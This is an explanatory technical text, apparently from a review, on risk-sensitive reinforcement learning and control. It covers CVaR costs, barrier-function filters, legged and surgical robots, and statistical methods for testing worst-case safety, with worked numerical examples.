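Which of two models looks safer can depend on whether a benchmark counts omissions and whether it weights errors by severity. Suppose two models each advise on 100 patients. The first recommends an unnecessary blood test for ten of them, causing 1 unit of harm each time. The second recommends nothing harmful, but for three patients it fails to mention an urgent referral, causing 100 units of harm each time. If the benchmark counts only harmful recommendations, the first model has ten errors and the second has none. If it also counts omissions but ignores severity,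 the second still looks safer, with three errors to the first model's ten. If it counts omissions and weights errors by severity, the first model causes 10 units of harm and the second causes 300.

Counting omissions also penalises a model that avoids harmful recommendations by telling the clinician to use their judgement every time. But if a benchmark counted only omissions, a model could do well by listing every test and treatment it knows.

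### What has reached patients

Very few offline agents have been tested in a trial. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 used only historical data, two used simulated patients and three included a prospective human trial. The three were a proof-of-concept trial of blood glucose control in type 2 diabetes (2023), a test of a controller for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease (2023) and a pilot study of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery (2026).

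The review lists no prospective trial for any of its sepsis agents, including the AI Clinician. The three agents in the review that did reach patients treat conditions in which doctors can usually see a poor response and correct it before it does lasting harm. In sepsis, a patient may die within hours, and it is often unclear afterwards whether a different dose would have helped. A trial would also have to be large to detect rare harms, and the researchers would have to state which harms they were looking for before it began.

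## Specifying risk for robot control

A robot's designer faces the same choices as the designer of a dosing agent, but much of the harm is easier to measure. A robot can sense its distance from a person, its speed and the force of a contact many times a second, whereas nobody can directly measure how much an extra litre of fluid has hurt a patient. Acting within tight limits of time and space is harder. A walking robot has a fraction of a second to choose its next step, and a safety margin a few centimetres too wide can leave it unable to pass through a door.

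### Turning physical harm into a cost

For collisions, Akella and colleagues suggest using the negative distance to the nearest obstacle as the cost, so that the cost rises as the robot gets closer. Noisy sensors make the distance uncertain, so the cost has a distribution, and the robot can minimise the cost's CVaR.

A cost that falls linearly with distance from a person keeps rewarding extra distance after it has stopped mattering. Suppose one route always passes 1.5 metres from a person, while another stays 5 metres away in 95% of cases and hits the person in the other 5%. The average distance on the riskier route is 4.75 metres, so a robot that maximises average distance takes it. A robot that minimises CVaR at α = 0.05 takes the safe route. But a well-chosen cost can partly replace a risk measure. A robot that minimises average cost would also take the safe route if its cost counted only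 how far it came within 1 metre of the person, because the safe route would then have zero cost.

Measuring risk by distance also leaves out speed. An arm moving at 2 metres per second towards someone's head from half a metre away will hit it in a quarter of a second, while a stationary arm at the same distance is harmless. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy of an impact. Contact force is more closely related to harm, but a force that bruises a forearm can blind an eye, and a force sensor in the robot's wrist can't identify which body part the robot has touched. The designer has to get that information from a camera or assume contact with the most vulnerable body part. A fixed penalty for falls has a similar problem, since it is the same for a fall in an empty warehouse and a fall onto a child.

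Reducing one cost can increase another. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that can take a doubtful route to a victim or look for another one. Suppose the detour takes 10 minutes longer, and the doubtful route has a 5% chance of trapping the robot, in which case a replacement arrives 3 hours later. The doubtful route has a slightly shorter average delay, at 9 minutes, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 180 minutes. If the victim can survive for only an hour, the designer should measure the chance of death instead of minutes of delay.

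A robot's software usually has several layers, such as one that builds a map, one that plans a route, and a controller that turns the route into motor commands. A learned policy may replace some or all of them. A designer can add caution in any layer, and the caution accumulates. Suppose the map's estimate of a wall's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and so does the controller's tracking of the planned route. If both errors are normally distributed and each layer has its own safety margin at α = 0.05, each margin is 2.06 standard deviations, and together they come to 41 centimetres. If the errors are also independent, their combined standard deviation is only 14 centimetres, and a single margin covering both is 29 centimetres. A robot 50 centimetres wide in a 1.2-metre corridor has 35 centimetres on each side, so it can get through with the single margin but not with the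 two separate ones.

### Risk maps of terrain

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition organised by the US military's research agency, sent robots through unmapped tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system developed for the challenge and tested on wheeled robots and on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Akella and colleagues call it the first system to use CVaR-based planning and control on a fully autonomous robot.

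The system works in six steps:

1. It merges recent scans, mostly from lasers, and separates the ground from obstacles, including low ceilings.
2. It divides the ground into a grid and estimates the height of each cell. Cells with few measurements get a more uncertain estimate.
3. It gives each cell a cost that combines the distance to the nearest obstacle, the height of the step to neighbouring cells, the slope, and the likelihood of slipping. A cell with no measurements at all may be a hole, because the laser never reached a surface there.
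4. It treats this cost as uncertain and replaces it with its CVaR at level α, which produces the risk map.
5. It searches the map for a path that keeps both the risk and the length low.
6. It plans the next few moments of motion in detail, with the robot's speed and turning limits included, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then plans again.

Suppose a robot has scanned a gravel slope well and given it an average cost of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A patch in shadow has an average cost of 0.25, but the robot has few measurements of it, so the standard deviation is 0.20. At α = 1, the robot crosses the shadow. At α = 0.05, if the costs are normally distributed, the gravel scores 0.40 and the shadow 0.66, so the robot takes the gravel. The choice changes at an α of about 0.8.

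This CVaR, unlike one calculated from past frequencies, depends partly on missing measurements, because they add to the spread in the map. A second scan from another angle could lower the risk assigned to the shadowed area even if the ground had not changed.

The last two steps divide the work because a full calculation over a long route would take too long. The path search considers only position, and gives each place a cost at least as high as its cost at any heading or speed. It therefore treats a slope that is safe to climb head-on, but could tip a robot driving across it, as dangerous from every direction. This errs towards safety, but can make the search miss the only usable route.

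Dixit and colleagues use nested risk, which applies CVaR again at every step of the path. For a path of 100 cells, each with a normally distributed cost whose standard deviation is 0.05, nested CVaR at α = 0.05 adds 10.3 to the average cost of the path. If the errors in different cells are independent, many of them cancel, and static CVaR, which is applied once to the total cost, adds only 1.03. The nested figure is then ten times too cautious for someone who cares about the total. But if all the errors have one cause, such as a misjudged tilt of the laser that shifts the whole map, they don't cancel and static CVaR also adds 10.3. The usual objection that nested risk is too cautious is therefore weaker for a robot with a badly aligned sensor.

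The design's main attraction is that a single α sets the caution of the whole system on any mixture of slopes, rubble, mud and low ceilings. In simulations on random maps, the robot took longer, less risky paths when α was small, and shorter, riskier ones when α was near 1. Neither extreme would have suited the course of the final competition. It had an office area with corridors so narrow that wide safety margins could make them impassable, and a doorway that hid a flight of stairs, which is a sudden drop for a wheeled robot. In one cave, the floor rose and the ceiling sloped down until the two were hard to tell apart.

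The field runs showed that the system could work in such places in real time. They are weaker evidence for CVaR itself, because Akella and colleagues describe the field results as qualitative and compare different levels in simulation.

A single α also can't capture how much worse one hazard is than another. Getting stuck in mud ends a mission, while driving off a ledge destroys the robot and may injure someone below. If the cost in step 3 gives both the same value, no choice of α will distinguish between them.

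Akella and colleagues suggest that the robot could also change α while operating, for instance by accepting more risk when it finds no feasible path. A robot that has driven into a dead end may have no better option. But a robot is most likely to find every path blocked where the ground is worst, so this rule makes it less cautious in the most dangerous places. The rule is easier to defend in an empty cave than in a collapsed building where people may be lying under the rubble. In such a building, a stuck robot should probably ask for help before accepting more risk.

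### Barrier functions that correct a planned step

A barrier function h assigns each state of the robot a number that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary of the safe region, and negative when the state is unsafe. The distance to a wall is a simple example. A controller that keeps h from becoming negative keeps the robot safe, but when each movement is partly random, there may be no controller that can guarantee this for every outcome.

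Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, require instead that the average of h over its worst outcomes stay high enough after each step:

CVaR_α(h(next state)) ≥ b·h(current state).

Higher values of h are safer, so CVaR here is the average of the lowest fraction α of outcomes. The constant b, between 0 and 1, limits how much of its current margin the robot may use up in one step; at b = 0.5, it may use up half.

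The rule filters the steps proposed by an existing controller. For each proposed step, the filter searches for the closest permitted step. If the proposed step already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose a robot stands 1 metre from a wall and its controller proposes moving 40 centimetres towards it. In 10% of steps, the robot lurches a further 30 centimetres towards the wall. With b = 0.5, the distance after the step, measured by either the average or CVaR, must be at least half the current distance, which is 50 centimetres here. The average distance would be 57 centimetres, so a filter based on the average allows the step. At α = 0.1, CVaR counts only the worst 10% of outcomes, which leave 30 centimetres, so the CVaR filter shortens the step to 20 centimetres. The permitted step shrinks as the robot nears the wall and reaches zero at 60 centimetres. If a lurch takes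 the robot closer than that, the filter makes it step back.

When there are several obstacles, the filter applies the condition to the smallest of the barrier values, because a step can pass a separate check for each obstacle and still be too risky overall. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a corridor, 50 centimetres from each wall, and lurches 40 centimetres to the left in 5% of steps and to the right in another 5%. For the left wall alone, half of the worst 10% of outcomes leave 10 centimetres and the other half leave 50. The average is 30 centimetres, which is above the required 25, and the same is true for the right wall. But the distance to the nearer wall is 10 centimetres in all of the worst 10% of outcomes, so the filter rejects the step.

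Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if a controller can meet the condition at every step, the nested CVaR of h after t steps is at least bᵗ times the starting value of h, and so never becomes negative. The proof requires only that the risk measure be monotone and positively homogeneous.

The paper's formula for CVaR has an error that matters to anyone who implements it. The words and the diagram describe the average of the lowest values of h, but the printed formula averages the highest, which are the safest outcomes. The proof doesn't expose the error because both averages have the properties it uses. The printed optimisation problem also lets the program choose the trial cut-off freely, and a high enough cut-off satisfies the condition for any step at all. A correct version for values where higher is better is

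CVaR_α(h) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − h, 0)]/α }.

The cut-off s can be chosen freely here, because if the condition holds for some s, it also holds for the true CVaR. For robots with linear dynamics and a linear barrier, this version also gives a simpler optimisation problem than the one in the paper.

The main application is to Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. Walking is too complicated to calculate in full at every step, so the controller uses a simplified model, a pendulum balanced on the stance foot, and changes the robot's path by adjusting the size of its steps. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the difference between the pendulum and the robot as a random disturbance. They estimated the range of this disturbance by simulating many styles of walking. The filter adjusts each step so that the robot stays between the obstacles on either side.

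In simulation, the robot left the safe region both without a filter and with a filter based on the average, but it stayed inside with the CVaR filter. Akella and colleagues also tested the filter on the physical robot at the California Institute of Technology. The planned route was a wavy line that would have crossed the boundaries of the safe region, and the filter changed the route to keep the robot inside. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position precisely, which few robots outside a laboratory can rely on.

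This demonstrates the mechanism well, but it gives no failure rate over repeated runs. The filter also treated every sampled disturbance as equally likely, because its designers knew the range of the errors better than their frequencies. If large errors are rare, the filter was more cautious than its α suggests. It gave no weight to any kinds of error that the simulations missed, such as those caused by a slippery floor. Akella and colleagues add that constructing a suitable barrier function for a complex robot remains an open problem.

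### Choosing a policy on the robot

A fixed α can make a robot too cautious on one surface and not cautious enough on another. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) therefore trains policies at several values of α for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and uses an algorithm to choose among them during operation.

Each policy learned in simulation, on flat ground, in about 15 minutes, with 2,048 virtual robots walking in parallel. It maximises the expected return while a limit on CVaR penalises bad outcomes. In terms of costs, the limit follows the policy's own recent VaR rather than a fixed standard of safety. Since CVaR is never below VaR, the policy will usually exceed the limit, so the constraint keeps pushing it to improve its worst outcomes, however good or bad they are. The listed reward terms include no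 separate penalty for falling, but a fall lowers the return because the robot tilts and stops moving as commanded.

Zeng and Dixit compared five levels of α with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores risk, in eight simulated conditions that differed from training. At α = 0.05, the robot achieved nearly twice PPO's return, both on average and in the worst cases, when its speed readings drifted or its commands arrived late. At α = 0.25, it did best with altered friction and with outdated sensor readings. PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor settings.

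They then tried three of the policies on the physical robot. One task used a ramp. In another, the robot had to stay on its feet for 80 seconds on artificial grass with soft cones 11 centimetres high hidden underneath.

| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on grass | Average time upright on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 77.0 s | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 59.2 s | 1.14 |
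| PPO | 30% | 55% | 64.2 s | 1.09 |

Both risk-averse policies beat PPO on both surfaces, although the margins are uncertain. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each policy and surface, but their percentages are consistent with 20. With 20 trials each, two equally reliable policies would show a gap at least as large as that between 85% and 55% about 8% of the time. In simulation, PPO was best on a slope, but on the real ramp the robot running PPO lost its balance after unexpected contacts.

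The success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. At α = 0.05, the robot was unable to climb the ramp in 30% of trials, while PPO's failures included falls. Falling is more dangerous than stopping at the foot of the ramp because the robot could land on someone.

The robot chooses a policy with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among options whose rewards are unknown in advance. The robot runs one policy for 10 time steps, about a fifth of a second, and records the reward. Each policy's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot runs that policy more often. The policy with the highest score runs next. Within about two minutes, the algorithm settled on PPO for flat ground and α = 0.25 for the ramp, in each case the policy with the highest reward.

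On grass, it dropped the α = 0.05 policy, which had kept the robot upright most often, and divided its choices between the other two. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the algorithm overlooks execution risk because it uses the same reward as training. The short trials probably make this worse. A stumble can take longer than a fifth of a second to become a fall, and by then another policy may be in control, so the fall is counted against that policy instead.

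The policies rank differently by reward over the whole task. Average time upright multiplied by reward per second is roughly 78 for α = 0.05, 70 for PPO and 67 for α = 0.25. An algorithm that scored complete 80-second walks might therefore have kept the cautious policy, even without a penalty for falling. It would also have needed many more minutes of walking to learn this, and more falls, because trying out policies on a real robot includes running the bad ones.

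Zeng and Dixit's method uses the worst outcomes directly when it updates the policy. A humanoid controller from 2026 uses CVaR only to adjust the weight of its penalty, and updates the policy using the expected cost. This difference can decide what the robot learns. Suppose two gaits have the same speed and the same average harm of 2 units, but their CVaRs are 2 and 40. If the robot uses the dangerous gait and the cap on CVaR is 10, the penalty weight rises. But the policy update multiplies that weight by 2 for both gaits, so it does not favour the safer one. The controller therefore does not minimise CVaR, although its label suggests that it does. It can still become safer by reducing average harm, and it may work well where gaits with high average harm also have the worst accidents.

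### Learning the level and the margin together

A robot in a crowd may need to be more cautious towards some people than others at the same moment. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with a CVaR barrier filter to vary caution in this way. Ten times a second, a neural network proposes a movement and chooses a level α and an extra safety margin for each nearby obstacle. The filter then adjusts the proposed movement as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for the three nearest obstacles.

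The network can't set a lenient level for every obstacle, because its levels for those three must add up to 0.5. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, an equal split keeps the robot about 1.5 standard deviations from each obstacle. Setting α to 0.02 for the most threatening obstacle and 0.24 for each of the other two keeps the robot about 2.4 standard deviations from the first and 1.3 from the others.

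In the simulation, each obstacle mostly moves forward but sometimes veers left or right. The filter requires the condition to hold for each of these three possibilities separately. This is more cautious than applying the condition to the mixture, but it gives a formula the robot can solve quickly.

DiffCVaR trains its network with the filter running, and the learning signal passes through the filter, so the network learns from the movement the robot actually makes. A filter added after training has to correct a policy that never learned to work with it. In a crowd of 20 obstacles, adding a filter after training raised a plain policy's success rate from 58.2% to 65.0%. DiffCVaR reached the goal in 97.0% of 500 runs and collided in 2.6%. BarrierNet, which also trains with its filter but assumes that obstacles move predictably, reached the goal in 83.2%.

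CVaR did not help controllers that don't learn. A plain barrier controller succeeded in 57.0% of runs, one with CVaR at a fixed level in 54.6%, and one that adjusted the level by a hand-written rule in 52.0%. Wang and colleagues explain that in dense crowds such controllers often have no movement that satisfies all their conditions.

To find out which parts of DiffCVaR mattered, they removed some of them:

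| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Learned level and learned margin | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Fixed level, learned margin | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Learned level, fixed margin | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| Fixed level, fixed margin | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| No filter | 80.4% | 19.6% |

Learning the level made almost no difference while the margin was fixed. Learning the margin raised success by about 7 points, and learning the level as well added another 5, so the margin contributed more than the risk measure did. The version without a filter succeeded in 80.4% of runs, compared with 58.2% for the plain policy. Wang and colleagues distinguish this version by how it represents the obstacles around it. A large part of the improvement over plain learning seems to have come from that representation.

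The robot's speed with DiffCVaR is unclear. One table lists an average travel time of 6.9 seconds in successful runs, and another lists 14.4 seconds for what appears to be the same policy with the same success rate. At 14.4 seconds, the robot would take more than twice as long as the version without a filter.

With 30 obstacles instead of 20, DiffCVaR still reached the goal in 88.2% of runs, compared with 42.4% for the plain policy. This is encouraging because the network had not trained on crowds that dense. But the simulator supplied the true probabilities of each obstacle's movements, and a robot among real people would have to estimate them.

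Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is very weak at the settings they used. If the levels add up to 0.5 at each step, the simplest form of the theorem guarantees only that each step has at least a 50% chance of being safe. A tighter form raises this to about 80%, but the guaranteed chance of staying safe for all 69 steps of a 6.9-second run is then only about 1 in 5 million. To guarantee 95% over the whole run, the simple form would need the levels to add up to no more than about 0.0007 at each step. The program also relaxes the conditions when no movement satisfies them, so the guarantee lapses when the danger is greatest. The 97% success rate is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

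### Varying the attitude to risk during training

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that a single α describes caution too narrowly, because CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. Their agent learns a list of quantiles, as other distributional agents do, and weights them in many different ways.

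During training, the agent draws random weights for the quantiles at each decision and takes the action that looks best under them. It therefore tries some actions that a cautious agent would favour and some that a bold one would. Most of this variety comes early because the random weights fade. By step 50,000, about 90% of the total weight is spread evenly over the quantiles.

During use, the agent judges each action by the least favorable set of weights among those within a small relative entropy ρ of equal weighting. This is equivalent to using EVaR at level α = e^(−ρ).

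Zhang and colleagues set ρ to 0.005 for a simulated boat, which corresponds to an α of 0.995. For normally distributed costs, this adds only a tenth of a standard deviation to the average. For a simulated drone, they set ρ to 0.0001, which adds about a seventieth. They chose both values by testing candidates on separate scenarios, so the most successful agents were nearly risk-neutral.

The boat has to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools that its sensors can't detect directly. In the hardest setting, with 150 layouts, the success rates were:

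| Attitude to risk in use | Ordinary training | Training with varied weights |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Average (α = 1) | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Worst weights within ρ | – | 86.7% |

Most of the gain came from training. When actions were judged by the average, training with varied weights raised success by 9.4 points, or 14 of the 150 layouts. Judging actions by the worst weights added another 4 points, or 6 layouts, which could be due to chance. For the drone, the same change raised success from 84.0% to 84.3%, a difference of one flight in 300.

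With strong caution (α = 0.25), the new agent recorded a collision in 90.7% of the boat's runs. This may be partly because the study counts leaving the permitted area as a collision. In the easiest setting, the few successful runs at this level took 146 seconds on average, compared with 34 for the risk-neutral version. Caution about each movement doesn't protect a vehicle that can't stay still, since a boat that slows down in a current may drift out of bounds or into something.

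The drone results also qualify the claim that the method reduces collisions. The new agent crashed in 7.0% of flights with its worst-case weights, while the ordinary distributional agent crashed in 6.0% to 8.0%, depending on its α setting. However, the new agent reached the goal in 84.3% of flights, compared with 70.2% for the best ordinary version. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a crash is compared with a flight that runs out of time.

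### Surgical robots

In robotic surgery, each movement of the robot is both a motor command and a treatment. The cost function has to account for the instrument's force on tissue and its distance from the nearest blood vessel, just as it would account for force and distance for any robot working near something fragile. It also has to account for later harms, such as infection or a reopened wound, and for the harm of leaving the operation incomplete.

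A barrier filter shows how these harms conflict. Suppose a blade is 3 millimetres from a vessel, and in the worst 5% of moments the patient's breathing moves the vessel 1 millimetre towards it. With α = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the blade may advance by half a millimetre. At 2 millimetres from the vessel, it may not advance at all. If a tumour extends to within 1 millimetre of the vessel, the robot will always leave part of it behind. A surgeon might accept a small risk of bleeding, which an operating team can often control, to remove the whole tumour. Choosing α and b is therefore a clinical decision, because an engineer who sets them to protect the vessel also determines how much of the tumour stays in the patient.

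The robot could instead cut as far as the filter allows and let the surgeon finish. This is sensible if the surgeon is ready and the robot stops at a point where a person can continue. A handover halfway through a stitch, for example, leaves the surgeon with a needle in the tissue and a thread under tension. The designer should therefore include the state at handover in the cost function and have the robot hand over between stitches where possible.

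Very little of this work has reached patients. An August 2026 systematic review of 220 studies found no report of a robot using reinforcement learning autonomously inside a living human, so designers have no clinical record of how such robots fail. The designer of a filter set to α = 0.05 needs to know what the worst 5% of movements look like in living tissue, and for now has to infer this from simulators, artificial or animal tissue, or operations that people performed. The review also found explicit safety methods, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulatory requirements in under 3% of the applied studies.

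## Testing how the agent behaves in the worst cases

A designer who trains an agent on CVaR or adds a barrier filter still has to find out how the finished agent behaves when things go badly. An average score from a few hundred runs doesn't answer that question. Akella and colleagues describe a test procedure that does, in four steps:

1. Write the requirement precisely enough for a program to check it.
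2. Score each run by how far it meets or misses the requirement.
3. Sample runs at random, varying the starting position, the obstacles and the disturbances.
4. Use the scores to bound the tail, for example by finding a cost that at most 1% of runs exceed.

The tester needs only the scores, so the procedure works for any controller, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution.

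### Turning a requirement into a score

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. To "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a delivery robot that must stay out of areas C and D from time 0 to 3, reach area A between times 1 and 2, and reach area B within 1 unit of time after that. In symbols, the requirement is

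G[0,3](not C and not D) and F[1,2](A and F[0,1] B),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The inner window, [0,1], starts when the robot is at A.

A program can check whether a run meets this requirement and calculate by how much it passes or fails. For an area the robot must reach, the score at each moment is the robot's distance to the area's edge, positive inside and negative outside. For an area it must avoid, the signs are reversed. Conditions joined by "and" get the lowest of their scores, and conditions joined by "or" get the highest. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

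Lindemann and colleagues compare six routes. One enters D and scores −0.15, another narrowly avoids D and scores 0.01, and the other four score 0.25. A positive score is a safety margin, meaning the robot still meets the requirement if its position at every moment shifts by less than the score.

The score measures lateness as distance. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and would reach B one second late is still about 1 metre from B at the deadline, so it scores about −1 metre.

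The score also doesn't measure harm unless the tester builds harm into it. Suppose an insulin agent must always keep blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Readings of 54 and 196 both score −16, but on Kovatchev's rescaled glucose scale, 54 misses its limit by 0.48 and 196 by 0.16, so the tester should write the requirement in rescaled units. "Always" also gives one minute at 54 the same score as a night at 54. A second requirement, that blood sugar return above 70 within 15 minutes of any reading below it, would distinguish them.

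Lindemann and colleagues then made the positions of C and D uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each direction, and simulated each route 15,000 times. For each share of runs, the table shows the margin that at least that share keeps, with 99% confidence.

| Route | Margin with C and D known | 90% of runs | 95% of runs | 97.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | −0.001 | −0.086 |
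| 4 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

The three routes look equally good on a known map. Routes 4 and 6 still look the same at 90%, and their averages don't separate them either, because the bounds on those averages overlap. Route 6 is clearly safer only farther into the tail.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability ε in each run, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − ε)^N. An agent that fails at least 10% of the time therefore has at most a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. A tester who sees 50 clean runs can claim a success rate of at least 90% with about 99.5% confidence. This confidence level describes how rarely the test passes an agent with a success rate below 90%. It is not the probability that this particular agent reaches 90%, which also depends on how many of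 the agents tested fall short.

For 95% confidence, N must be large enough that (1 − ε)^N is at most 0.05, so N must be at least about 3/ε. The same inequality gave the 5.8% upper limit on the rate of severe reactions after 50 patients had taken treatment B without one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Runs needed with a bound on the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
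| 10% | 29 | 185 |
| 1% | 299 | about 18,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 18 billion |

Akella and colleagues note that standards for products such as cars and flight software can require failure rates of one in a million or even one in a billion. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a billion runs takes 3 billion runs without a failure. At 15 seconds per run, one robot would need about 1,400 years.

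To support 99% success at 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 runs if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is allowed. The tester has to decide on this allowance beforehand. Restarting the test after every failure makes it too easy to pass. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

The rule also works for scores. With 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future runs will have a higher cost than the highest observed, which makes that cost an upper bound on VaR at α = 0.01. The tester can also bound CVaR if the worst possible cost is known. Suppose the highest observed cost is 5 and the worst possible is 100. In the least favourable case, the worst 5% of runs consist of 1% with a cost of 100 and 4% with a cost of 5, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 24, of which 20 comes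 from the 1% of runs that are worse than any in the test.

### Bounding the whole distribution

The last column of the table comes from a more general bound, which limits how far the observed share of runs below any cost can be from the true share. With confidence 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points each way. If 97% of the runs had a cost of 5 or less, the true share is between 92.7% and 100%.

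The bound holds for all costs at once, so the tester can choose α after seeing the results. But 1,000 runs are too few for it to limit the worst 1%. To be sure that 99% of all runs fall below some cost, the tester would have to see 103.3% of the test runs fall below it, which is impossible.

The bound is weak in the tail because its margin is the same everywhere and has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where chance variation is greatest. In 1,000 runs, the observed share below the true median has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for the share beyond the true 1% cut-off. A tester who fixes α = 0.01 in advance can get a much tighter bound by counting down from the highest cost. With 1,000 runs, the fifth-highest cost is an upper bound on VaR at that level with 97% confidence.

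CVaR is harder to bound because it depends on how large the rare costs are. For N runs and confidence 1 − δ, Lindemann and colleagues use an upper margin of (b − a)·√(5·ln(3/δ)/(αN)), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible costs. At α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, reducing the margin to a tenth of the cost range takes about 41,000 runs.

### A controller that is better on average and worse in the tail

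Lindemann and colleagues applied these bounds to neural networks that steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car takes a double left turn at 20 kilometres per hour. It starts up to 1 metre off its path and up to 23 degrees off course, with random noise on the steering, and must always stay within 2.25 metres of the path.

One network learned to imitate the simulator's own controller, and another learned a barrier function from that controller's driving. Each drove 1,000 runs. The table gives costs in metres beyond the limit, so negative values are inside it. The ranges have a stated confidence of 99%.

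| Measure | Imitation controller | Barrier controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limit | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Average cost | −0.61 to −0.25 | −0.74 to −0.38 |
| VaR, α = 0.15 | −0.26 to −0.17 | −0.13 to 0.14 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.46 | 0.11 to 1.13 |
| CVaR, α = 0.15 | −2.35 to 1.44 | −1.97 to 1.82 |

On average, the barrier controller stayed about 56 centimetres inside the limit and the imitation controller about 43. But the barrier controller broke the limit in 137 runs, compared with 25 for the imitation controller, so a tester who compared only averages would have picked the controller that leaves its lane five times as often.

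The ranges support this less firmly than the success rates do. The two controllers' ranges overlap for the average, for CVaR and for VaR at α = 0.05, and are separate only for VaR at α = 0.15. The CVaR ranges are useless because both upper limits are above 1.25 metres, where Lindemann and colleagues capped the cost, and CVaR can't exceed that cap. They acknowledge that this estimate is "not tight and very conservative". Without the margins, the CVaR estimates are −0.09 for the imitation controller and 0.29 for the barrier controller.

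The upper bounds for VaR at α = 0.05 don't follow from the published formula. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the formula's margin is 5.1 percentage points, more than the 5% in the tail, so it gives no upper bound. A one-sided version has a margin of 4.8 points and would give one, but the paper doesn't state that version. The failure counts are still enough to compare the two controllers. If the imitation controller broke the limit in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing 25 or fewer failures in 1,000 would be below 1 in 1,000. Its VaR at α = 0.05 is therefore almost certainly inside the limit, and the barrier controller's is outside.

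Lindemann and colleagues also tested a second requirement, which ignored the first 10 seconds of each run. The barrier controller then stayed within the limit in every run, while the imitation controller still did so in only 97.5%. All 137 of the barrier controller's failures under the first requirement therefore happened while the car was recovering from a bad start, and the car then returned to its lane and stayed there. The imitation controller's 25 failures all involved leaving the lane, or still being outside it, after the first 10 seconds.

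The imitation controller is safer if it takes over from a driver who has drifted to one side, but the barrier controller may be safer if the car nearly always starts in the middle of the lane. The test made starts about 1 metre off the path as common as starts near the centre, and the controllers' ranking in the worst cases depends on that choice.

### A four-legged robot among obstacles

Akella and colleagues describe a test in which a four-legged robot had to avoid collisions for 150 steps of a tenth of a second each. The robot's starting position and heading, its goal and the positions of four obstacles were random in every run. Each run's score was the lowest ratio, over all steps, of the barrier function's next value to its current value. A score of 0.8 means the robot never used up more than a fifth of its safety margin in one step, and a negative score means it left the safe region.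 All 50 runs had positive scores, so the rule for clean runs supports a success rate of at least 90% with 99.5% confidence. The sample size is 50 runs, not 7,500 steps, because steps within a run depend on each other.

*A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella and Ames, 2022) developed the method behind this test. The method finds the largest γ for which every sampled step satisfies h(next) ≥ γ·|h(current)|, where h is the barrier function. A positive γ gives the tester a bound, while a negative γ means that the step responsible is a counterexample the designer can study.

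In a later test, the same group sampled 300 runs of a four-legged robot and 300 of a team of robots. Both had to make progress towards a goal within 10 seconds without hitting anything. The lower limit on performance in the worst 1% of runs was positive for both, so each controller had a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. The group then checked the limits against 20,000 runs, about 200 of which fall in the worst 1%, and found both correct.

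The large sample describes these two controllers much more precisely than the first 300 runs did. It is a weak check on the 95% confidence level, because a method that worked only 80% of the time would still have a 64% chance of getting both limits right. The proof is better evidence for that level if the runs are independent.

Both controllers then succeeded in the hardware trials, but passing in simulation doesn't guarantee success on hardware. When Akella and Ames tested the Robotarium, a laboratory system of small wheeled robots, it passed in simulation, but tests on the real robots produced counterexamples.

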